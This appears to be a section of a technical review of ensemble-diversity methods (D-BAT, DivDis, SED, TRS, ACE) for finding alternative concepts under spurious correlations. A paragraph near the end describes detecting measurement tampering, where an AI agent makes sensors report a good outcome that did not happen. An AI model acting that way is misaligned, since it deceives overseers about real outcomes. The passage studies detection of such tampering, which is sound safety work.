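The best architecture can also depend on the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with a constructed example. Their intended labeling divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They then used Task Discovery to find two other labelings, one easiest for a fully connected network to learn and the other easiest for a ResNet-18. They trained on roughly 12,000 images on which all three labelings agreed, so head 1 learned the unintended labeling that was easiest for its architecture.

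They then chose unlabeled images on which the intended labeling was always the opposite of one unintended labeling and unrelated to the other. The table gives accuracy on the intended task.

| Labeling that the intended one always contradicts | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's favorite | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's favorite | 55.4% | 77.0% |

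D-BAT trains head 2 to reverse head 1 on every unlabeled image. In the first row, reversing the fully connected network's first head gives the intended labeling, so its second head does well. Reversing the ResNet-18's first head gives a labeling that is right on only half of the images. In the second row, the results for the two networks are swapped.

A similar experiment with a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 gave a weaker reversal. The transformer led 76.4% to 58.1% in one case, and the ResNet-18 led 79.0% to 68.1% in the other.

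Ordinary datasets are unlikely to oppose two architectures this neatly. But the example shows that the best network on one unlabeled dataset may not be the best on another. It also explains why a person may not be able to predict from the images alone whether D-BAT will succeed, since success depends on which shortcut head 1 takes. Benoit and colleagues expect a similar dependence for DivDis but didn't test it.

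### Linear heads on frozen features

In these experiments, training could change the pretrained weights. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues instead kept the extractor frozen. For the Camelyon17 tissue images, they took networks that other researchers had trained on the same task and replaced only the last layer with 12 linear heads on 1,024 features.

The input gradient of a linear head with respect to its features is just its list of weights, which is the same for every image. The orthogonality penalty therefore makes the weight lists orthogonal. With 1,024 features, there is plenty of room for heads that differ only in directions along which tissue images hardly vary. To prevent this, Teney and colleagues used PCA to find the 12 directions of greatest variation, projected the weights onto them, and penalized similarity between the projections. Heads could then no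 longer earn the reward through the other 1,012 directions. (This is the hard projection that had failed with nonlinear networks.)

The table shows the accuracy of the best head on images from a new hospital. The last column gives the gain averaged across ten extractors that differed only in random seed.

| Training of the 12 heads | First extractor | Average gain, ten extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.4% | – |
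| Orthogonality only | 74.6% | 2.6 points |
| Orthogonality after projection | 81.6% | 6.0 points |
| The same, then fine-tuned and combined | 82.5% | 6.8 points |

Projection gave its largest gain, 13.2 points, with the first extractor, but only 0.1 points with another. The choice of extractor also affected accuracy more than the choice of method. With ordinary heads, accuracy ranged from 60.2% to 78.5% across the ten extractors.

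Teney and colleagues chose the best head using test labels, which favors any method that makes the heads vary. Ordinary heads all performed almost identically, while orthogonality made some better and some worse. The best of 12 varied heads will usually beat 12 nearly identical ones, even if the differences are arbitrary. The comparison between orthogonality with and without projection is fairer, because in both cases the best head is chosen from 12 varied ones. In practice, a person might not need many labels to choose. In a few repeated experiments, accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, predicted accuracy on the rest almost perfectly.

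Projection made less difference on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Teney and colleagues trained small networks on 2,048 frozen image features to answer yes-or-no questions, and tested them separately on questions whose correct answers are unusual. The best of three ordinary models scored 66.5% on those questions, and the best of 16 scored 67.3%.

With orthogonality alone, three to eight models reached 66.2% to 67.1%, which was no real improvement. Teney and colleagues suggest that orthogonality could not find meaningful features in so many dimensions. But 12 and 16 models reached 69.8% and 69.6%, so orthogonality did help when there were enough models. Adding the on-manifold loss gave 72.5% with three models and 71.5% with 16, but 69.4% with 12, slightly below orthogonality alone. When the researchers included questions with other kinds of answers, three models with either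 penalty did no better than ordinary models on unusual answers.

### Features that the extractor has lost

Pagliardini and colleagues object to frozen extractors because simplicity bias can affect the extractor too. If the extractor has discarded a feature, no head can recover it. They saw signs of this in a network trained on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9, where both digits predicted the label. An existing method searches a trained network for a smaller part that relies on the intended feature, but every part it found in this network performed at chance when only the lower digit predicted the label. The network seemed to have ignored that digit completely.

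The Camelyon17 results show that this doesn't always happen. Those extractors had also learned from biased training images, but they contained information that their original last layers had not used and that improved accuracy at the new hospital. One likely reason is that no single property of the training hospitals predicted every label, so the networks could lower their training loss by learning others too.

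An extractor trained on different and more varied images avoids much of the problem. Teney and colleagues also used a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from the four-tile collages. The extractor had never seen the collages, so it could not have learned to rely on the handwritten digit alone. With orthogonality and the on-manifold loss, the best heads averaged 85.8% across the four tiles, compared with 62.6% for ordinary heads and 95.1% for heads trained on data like the test sets. However, ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, and a network pretrained on it might well discard the fine texture of a tumor.

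### Heads that become alike

Frozen features can also leave too little variety among heads. The cross-entropy loss of a linear head has no separate local minima, so heads that start from different random weights tend to reach the same solution. This explains why the ordinary heads on Camelyon17 were almost identical.

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) write that when small nonlinear heads on a frozen network all receive the same features, labels and loss, they can become so similar that adding more provides little new information. The researchers work with spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses, and want to use the heads' disagreement to flag satellite images unlike the training data.

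As a remedy, Anumasa and colleagues blur about 30% of the training images in each batch, ignore those images' labels, and reward the heads for predicting differently on them. Every head still learns the correct labels on the sharp images. The researchers chose blur after testing several kinds of corruption on five independently trained networks, because it made the networks least certain while preserving the overall layout of a scene.

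One study compared ensembles of 15 heads on three frozen networks. When disagreement among the heads was used to detect images from another collection, the ranking score rose from 0.933 to 0.960 for a spiking transformer and from 0.913 to 0.927 for a spiking ResNet. Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. These scores are indirect evidence, since they don't measure how similar the heads' predictions had been before.

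When used to find a second concept, the method has the same weakness as D-BAT, because heads could satisfy the reward by detecting blur and then giving arbitrary answers.

### Fifty heads on ImageNet

Most tests of diversity objectives use small datasets and few heads. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained up to 50 models on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. They used the same frozen vision transformer, DeiT3, for every model and trained a separate copy of its last two layers for each. In each batch, the method compares one random pair of models rather than all pairs, of which there are 1,225 with 50 models.

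The method, SED, uses the D-BAT loss without a separate unlabeled set. It applies the loss to the training images and gives more weight to difficult ones:

weight of an image = (ensemble's loss on the image) / (average loss in the batch)²

If the average loss is 2, as it might be early in training, an image with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. Later, when the average has fallen to 0.5, an image with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 4. Both images have twice the average loss, but the pressure to disagree grows as the ensemble becomes more reliable.

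When heads give conflicting answers on a labeled image, at most one answer can match the label, so SED pushes some heads away from the training labels. The heads are therefore no longer hypotheses in the strict sense of functions that fit all the training data.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for image networks. A single ordinary model scores 37.9%. "Varied settings" means an ensemble whose members train with different hyperparameters, such as learning rates.

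| Ensemble | Averaged predictions | Best single member |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 models | 39.9% | 37.9% |
| DivDis, 5 models | 36.3% | 35.8% |
| D-BAT loss, 5 models | 37.8% | 36.6% |
| SED, 5 models | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| Ordinary, 50 models | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| Varied settings, 50 models | 42.5% | 38.5% |
| SED, 50 models | 50.6% | 39.0% |

Averaging 50 SED models improved accuracy by almost 13 points over a single model, though accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by about two points. The best member improved by only 1.1 points, even though Rubinstein and colleagues selected it with test labels. The members made different errors that partly canceled out, and none had found a much better hypothesis. The gain is large for anyone who wants to average models, but the two-stage plan would get almost none of it because it keeps only one head.

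Examples from Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement was meaningful. For a comic-style picture of a cowboy hat, the models' answers included "cowboy hat" and "comic book". For other disputed pictures, they included "sea lion" and "otter", or the names of two similar dog breeds. These alternatives are plausible, perhaps because the frozen features already place similar categories close together.

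Stronger diversity pressure can make the hypotheses implausible even with frozen features. The five-model ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images averaged 5.00 different answers per ordinary validation photograph, the maximum possible. At most one of the five answers can be correct, so the models' average accuracy was about 20% or less. The ensemble could still detect corruption because a measure that accounts for the models' confidence was slightly higher for corrupted images than for ordinary ones.

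## Smooth boundaries and selective disagreement

Frozen features and small heads limit what a head can compute, while two other constraints limit where heads can disagree. Smoothness keeps a head's prediction from changing abruptly between similar photographs. Selective disagreement rewards differences only on photographs where the heads' predictions already tend to differ.

### What a limit on slope rules out

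A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

L thus limits the slope of each head's score. Between a training photograph x and another photograph x′, the score can change by at most L · |x − x′|, so if two heads with this limit give x the same score, their scores for x′ can differ by at most 2L · |x − x′|.

Suppose L is 0.5 and both heads give a photograph of a cow a log-odds score of 3 for "cow", which is a probability of 95%. For one head to classify a second photograph as a camel with equal confidence, its score must fall from 3 to −3, so the second photograph must be at least 12 units away from the first. If the photographs are 2 units apart, both heads give the second a score of at least 2, which is a probability of at least 88% for "cow".

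A limit like this excludes some of the meaningless differences described earlier. In the example with ground a, animal b and a faint pixel pattern s of strength 0.1 or −0.1, the heads a and b have a slope of 1, but the head 10s has a slope of 10. Under a limit of 1, the pattern can change a score by at most 0.2. The head that memorized camera grain needs a slope of about 20 to reverse its labels on 100 photographs.

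What the limit excludes depends on how we measure distance. The usual measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values. The table uses this measure for an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, each between 0 and 1, again with L = 0.5.

| Change to the image | Distance | Largest change in a score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step in most image files | 1.5 | 0.8 |
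| A thin chest drain appears, changing 150 pixels by 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| The whole image gets brighter by 0.1 | 38.8 | 19.4 |
| A different image replaces it, with values that typically differ by 0.3 | 116 | 58 |

Camera traces as faint as those in the first row cannot reverse a confident label, so a dataset detector can no longer rely on them. It can still work if the new photographs are all slightly brighter. A doctor would notice the drain at once, but it counts as a much smaller change than the brightness and cannot change the label of a head that starts at a score of 3. The last row shows that the limit hardly affects unrelated photographs. A head could satisfy it and still label most of a new collection arbitrarily, because few of the new photographs are near-copies of one another or of training photographs.

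The same problem and remedy appear in reinforcement learning. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to develop distinct skills without a task. Earlier methods rewarded mutual information between a skill's code z and the states the robot reached. Tiny differences between states can maximize that reward, and a four-legged robot learned to hold various poses without going anywhere. Park and colleagues instead reward (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, where φ is a learned summary of the robot's state, and require |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y|. The reward can then become large only if the robot's state changes a lot, and the same robot learned to travel far in almost every direction. They also rescaled the measurements of the robot's state so that no unit dominated the distance. In an appendix, they warn that the constraint may not be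 semantically meaningful when the robot observes only pixels.

### Smooth, orthogonal and still meaningless

Smoothness also fails to separate natural directions from unnatural ones. In the example with ground a, animal b and a corner pixel n that is always black, the heads a + n and a − n have a slope of √2, so a limit of 1 excludes them and keeps a and b. But the limit also allows this pair:

- (a + b)/2 + 0.71n
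- (a + b)/2 − 0.71n

Both heads output 1 for a cow on grass and −1 for a camel on sand. Their gradients, (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), have length 1 and are orthogonal. The two heads score every natural photograph identically, and both output 0 for a cow on sand. Lowering the slope limit doesn't help, because if two linear heads fit these labels and have orthogonal gradients, at least one of them must have a slope of at least 1. The smoothest single head is (a + b)/2, with a slope of 0.71, so strong smoothing favors mixing the two concepts over separating them.

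### Orthogonal gradients and adversarial transfer

*TRS* (2021) combines smoothness with a gradient penalty to defend ensembles against adversarial changes. A change transfers if two models both classify the original image correctly and both get the altered one wrong. The paper calls a model β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, and proves that

chance of transfer ≤ (ξ<sub>f</sub> + ξ<sub>g</sub>) / [ ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ]

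as long as the denominator is positive. The symbols are:

- ξ<sub>f</sub> and ξ<sub>g</sub>, the two models' average losses on ordinary images;
- ℓ, the lowest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on a natural image;
- ε, the largest change the attacker can make;
- B, the greatest length of either model's loss gradient;
- S, the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients on any input.

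The square root arises because the attacker's best step is a compromise between the two gradients. If the gradients are orthogonal, S is 0, and a step along one doesn't affect the other model. But a step halfway between them has a component along each equal to 71% of its length, so it can fool both models.

To compare the terms, suppose the two losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ = 4, ε = 0.5 and B = 2. If the gradients are constant (β = 0), making them orthogonal instead of identical lowers the upper bound only from 10% to 8.7%. If β is 8, the bound rises to 68% for orthogonal gradients, and there is no bound for identical ones. A lower bound in the same paper has roughly the form C − k√(1 − S<sub>min</sub>), where S<sub>min</sub> is the lowest cosine and C and k depend on each model separately. Similar gradients therefore make transfer likely, and both bounds get tighter as the models get smoother.

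If decision boundaries don't have to be smooth, two of them can zigzag around the same line so that they are orthogonal almost everywhere yet arbitrarily close together. They then divide the data in nearly the same way, as in the examples with unused directions.

### Penalizing slopes around the training points

The training loss in *TRS* adds two penalties for each pair of models. One is the absolute cosine between their loss gradients, which is lowest at a right angle. The other limits the gradients' length, in two steps:

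1. Search near each training image, changing no pixel by more than a set amount, for the point where the two models' gradients are longest.
2. Penalize the length of the gradients at that point.

The search matters because a function can be flat at a training point and steep beside it, and a penalty on the training points alone would not detect the steep part. The earlier example s = 1.45a − 0.45a³ has a slope of 0.1 at a = 1, where the training photographs are, but a slope of 1.11 at a = 0.5.

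The table compares three versions of the method. It gives the percentage of test images that each ensemble still classified correctly after an attack that takes 50 small steps along the gradient. The column headings give the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Penalty | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.15 | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
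| Cosine and gradient length at training points | 73.4 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| Cosine and greatest gradient length nearby | 93.0 | 85.1 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Results from a weaker attack are misleading. When the attacker took a single step of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the ensemble with only the cosine penalty kept 56.1% accuracy, while the smoothed ensemble kept 44.2%. The cosine-only ensemble's gradients were a poor guide for one large step, but 50 small steps defeated it completely.

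Even the 50-step figures were too optimistic. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) argue in *MORA* that ordinary attacks struggle with such ensembles because the members' gradients partly cancel, which makes the overall gradient small or inaccurate. Their own attack repeatedly reweights the members according to how easily it can fool each one. They tested several ensemble defenses, including TRS, and found that all were less robust than reported, to varying degrees. Most had accuracy at or near 0% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.02. Another ensemble defense's accuracy fell from 62% to 11% when *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) tested it with stronger attacks, using changes of up to 8/255.

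The finding that orthogonal gradients alone don't prevent transfer still holds under these evaluations, since a stronger attack cannot push accuracy below 0%. The size of smoothing's benefit is less certain, because part of its advantage in the table may come from gradients that are hard for attacks to use. Yu and colleagues also found that an attack can fool an ensemble while most of its members are still right, so an ensemble's robustness is a poor measure of how its members differ. None of these experiments tested whether smoothing helps heads find different concepts.

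### How much two accurate heads can disagree

*TRS* also bounds how often two classifiers can disagree on changed inputs. If each classifier is wrong on at most a share e of ordinary inputs, and the change shifts the distribution of inputs by at most ρ in total variation distance, they disagree on at most a share 2e + ρ of the changed inputs. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

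The proof works for any shift, including the one between labeled and unlabeled photographs. Suppose animal and ground conflict in 30% of the unlabeled photographs, and the other 70% come from the same source as the training set, so ρ is 0.3. Two heads that are each wrong on 2% of training-type photographs can disagree on at most 34% of new unlabeled ones, but D-BAT rewards disagreement on all of them. Heads can exceed 34% only if they memorize the particular photographs in the sample or if the two sets also differ in some other way, such as the camera. A better objective would therefore require disagreement on about the same share of photographs as those in which animal and ground conflict.

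### How ACE chooses where to disagree

ACE, the method of Daniels and colleagues, does this with a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of conflicts in the unlabeled data. Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the heads' probabilities of "cow". For each batch of N unlabeled photographs:

1. Compute p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>), the probability that head 1 says "cow" and head 2 "camel", and (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>, the probability of the reverse.
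2. Take the k photographs with the highest value of p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>), where k is N times the lower bound for that direction, rounded down. Call this set A. Choose set B in the same way for the opposite direction.
3. Train head 1 to label the photographs in A "cow" and those in B "camel", and train head 2 on the opposite labels.
4. Leave the remaining photographs out of the loss.

The diversity loss is

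(1/N) · [ Σ<sub>A</sub> −log( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) ) + Σ<sub>B</sub> −log( (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub> ) ]

and ACE adds it, with a weight that ranged from 1 to 8 in the experiments, to both heads' cross-entropy on the labeled data.

The following batch has six photographs and a lower bound of one in six for each direction, so k = 1. Head 1 has learned the ground, and head 2 has begun to respond to the animal.

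| Photograph | p<sub>1</sub> | p<sub>2</sub> | Head 1 "cow", head 2 "camel" | Head 1 "camel", head 2 "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Another cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Camel on sand | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Another camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Cow on sand | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Camel on grass | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

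ACE selects the camel on grass for A and the cow on sand for B. Their losses are −log 0.40 = 0.92 and −log 0.32 = 1.14, so the batch loss is 2.06/6 = 0.34. The gradient raises head 2's probability of "cow" for the cow on sand and lowers it for the camel on grass, which is correct for a head that should classify by animal. Under D-BAT, the other four photographs would account for 82% of the loss, although no concept justifies disagreement on them.

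If the bound is too high, the problem returns. With k = 2, ACE would also select the second cow on grass and train head 2 to call it a camel. This might be why it helps to raise the bound gradually from zero during training. In the ablation by Daniels and colleagues, this schedule made a large difference when the bound was 0.5 and conflicts were rare, but only a modest one when the bound was 0.1.

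### What the loss permits

Daniels and colleagues prove under what conditions the pair of true concepts minimizes each loss. D-BAT requires a mix rate of exactly 1. DivDis also requires one exact mix rate, which is 0.5 if both concepts split the data evenly. ACE only requires the true share of conflicts in each direction to be at least the bound.

They point out that this property is necessary but not sufficient. Ordinary training without a diversity term also has it, because two true concepts that fit the labels have the lowest possible training loss.

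ACE also permits far more arbitrary labelings than the other losses. In the earlier case of 100 unlabeled photographs, head 1 calls 50 cows and 50 camels. If the bound is 10% in each direction, head 2 reaches zero loss by confidently reversing at least 10 labels in each half. If it labeled the photographs by tossing a coin, it would fail to reverse that many only about six times in a million. By comparison, about one labeling in 13 makes the mutual information exactly zero (one in 79 if head 2 must also call half of the photographs cows), and a single labeling minimizes the D-BAT loss. ACE's loss therefore does little to identify the right answers, although it doesn't push heads into wrong ones. If the heads learn meaningful concepts, the reason must be how training proceeds from their first small differences, or the shape of the data.

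### Results against DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets in which two concepts fit every training label:

- a two-dimensional grid of points;
- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothes;
- handwritten digits joined to cars and trucks;
- Waterbirds;
- CelebA faces, where blond hair always goes with women and dark hair with men;
- pairs of sentences, where contradictions always contain a negation.

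ACE was compared with DivDis and D-BAT at different mix rates, with three runs per setting. ACE did better than both when its lower bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT were sensitive to mix rates that didn't suit their losses. On the three more realistic datasets, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did about as well as every other method, or better, on the worst-classified group of inputs.

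The comparison may be somewhat unfair to D-BAT, because it trains one model at a time and each of its models had half the batch size and half the training epochs. ACE also required choosing, for each dataset, whether to bound the two directions of conflict separately or together. A separate bound of 10% for each direction would be wrong on CelebA, where 49% of the unlabeled images can conflict in one direction and only 1% in the other. Daniels and colleagues combined the directions on the three realistic datasets and kept them separate on the others, and this choice significantly affected the results.

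They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds, whose training set includes some birds on the wrong background. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

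ACE's main advantage over DivDis is on the background. Its lead of about three points on the worst group is smaller than the 8.1-point standard deviation across DivDis runs. D-BAT improved to 89.6% on birds and 91.8% on backgrounds when one of its models trained on background labels instead. Daniels and colleagues think its first model then learned a cleaner version of the background, so disagreeing with it was a better signal for learning the bird.

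ACE's total loss on held-out data, which combines labeled source data with unlabeled target data, was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy. This gives ACE a practical advantage in choosing settings, because the loss can guide training without target labels. The lower bound can be chosen similarly, by raising it until this loss starts to climb. The signal was very strong on the artificial image datasets and moderately strong on the real ones. However, Daniels and colleagues set the threshold for "starts to climb" using the true mix rate and test results, and they call it somewhat ad hoc.

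ACE was then applied to measurement tampering, in which an AI agent makes sensors report a good outcome that didn't happen. One head should track the real outcome and the other the sensor readings. In these datasets, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two can conflict only when the outcome is bad and the sensors report a good one. The head that predicts "bad" where the heads disagree is therefore the one that tracks the outcome, and no labeled examples are needed to choose it. On one dataset, Diamond in a Vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialized detector. On another, Generated Stories, it beat DivDis and the simple baselines, but not that detector. Unlike ACE, the detector also used readings from cases of possible tampering.

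### Do human concepts have boundaries in sparse regions?

ACE is a form of self-training, which uses a model's own predictions as training labels. Daniels and colleagues explain that popular self-training methods rely on the cluster assumption: inputs form clusters, each cluster belongs to one class, and few inputs lie between classes. Training a head to be confident about photographs near its boundary pushes the boundary away from them, and the boundary can settle more easily where there are few photographs. If the boundaries of human concepts also lie in these sparse regions, this training favors those concepts over arbitrary labelings.

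The assumption is reasonable for cows and camels, since no animals lie halfway between them, but it fails for many other concepts. Smiles range from barely visible to broad, people's ages have no gap at the point where "young" ends, and a tumor can be at any stage of growth. Lee and colleagues had spread the points of the two-dimensional grid evenly over four squares, with no gaps at the borders. Daniels and colleagues replaced them with four tight clusters to fit the assumption.

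ACE may need the gaps less than this suggests. It trains only on the selected photographs, so with a low bound it can use broad smiles and clearly neutral faces and ignore everything in between. Hair also comes in every shade between blond and dark, yet ACE did well on CelebA. But when the loss excludes most of the faces near the boundary, those faces no longer help to place the boundary, and its position depends on what the network learns easily.

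Meaningless features can meet the assumption better than meaningful ones. Suppose the strength of a smile is spread evenly from −1 to 1, with the boundary at 0. Then 20% of faces are within 0.2 of the boundary. Suppose also that the faint pattern s forms two clusters at 0.1 and −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. Only about three photographs in 100,000 are within 0.02 of the boundary, which is proportionally the same distance. A method that favors boundaries in sparse regions would choose the invisible pattern over the smile. The same is true of a watermark, a file format or the make of a camera, which have no intermediate values.

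A dataset detector, which only distinguishes old photographs from new ones, also meets these criteria. If the old and new photographs come from different cameras and each shows either grass or sand, they form four clusters. The detector changes its answer only in the gaps between clusters, and its ACE loss is zero.

With few photographs and many pixels, most of pixel space is sparse. The grain patterns of any two photographs in the earlier example are nearly orthogonal, so a boundary can pass between them without coming close to either. Almost any labeling of the photographs therefore has its boundaries in empty space. The assumption that boundaries lie in sparse regions is informative only if photographs that share a concept are close together. Pixel distance doesn't ensure this, and the smoothness assumption has the same problem.

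Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree "on the basis of unrelated features" as long as they still fit the labeled data. As possible remedies, they suggest penalizing the distance between the network's representations of old and new inputs, or between those of inputs in the same class. Bringing the representations of old and new inputs closer together would make it harder to tell which dataset an input came from, but it wouldn't remove a watermark or an invisible pattern that occurs in both datasets.
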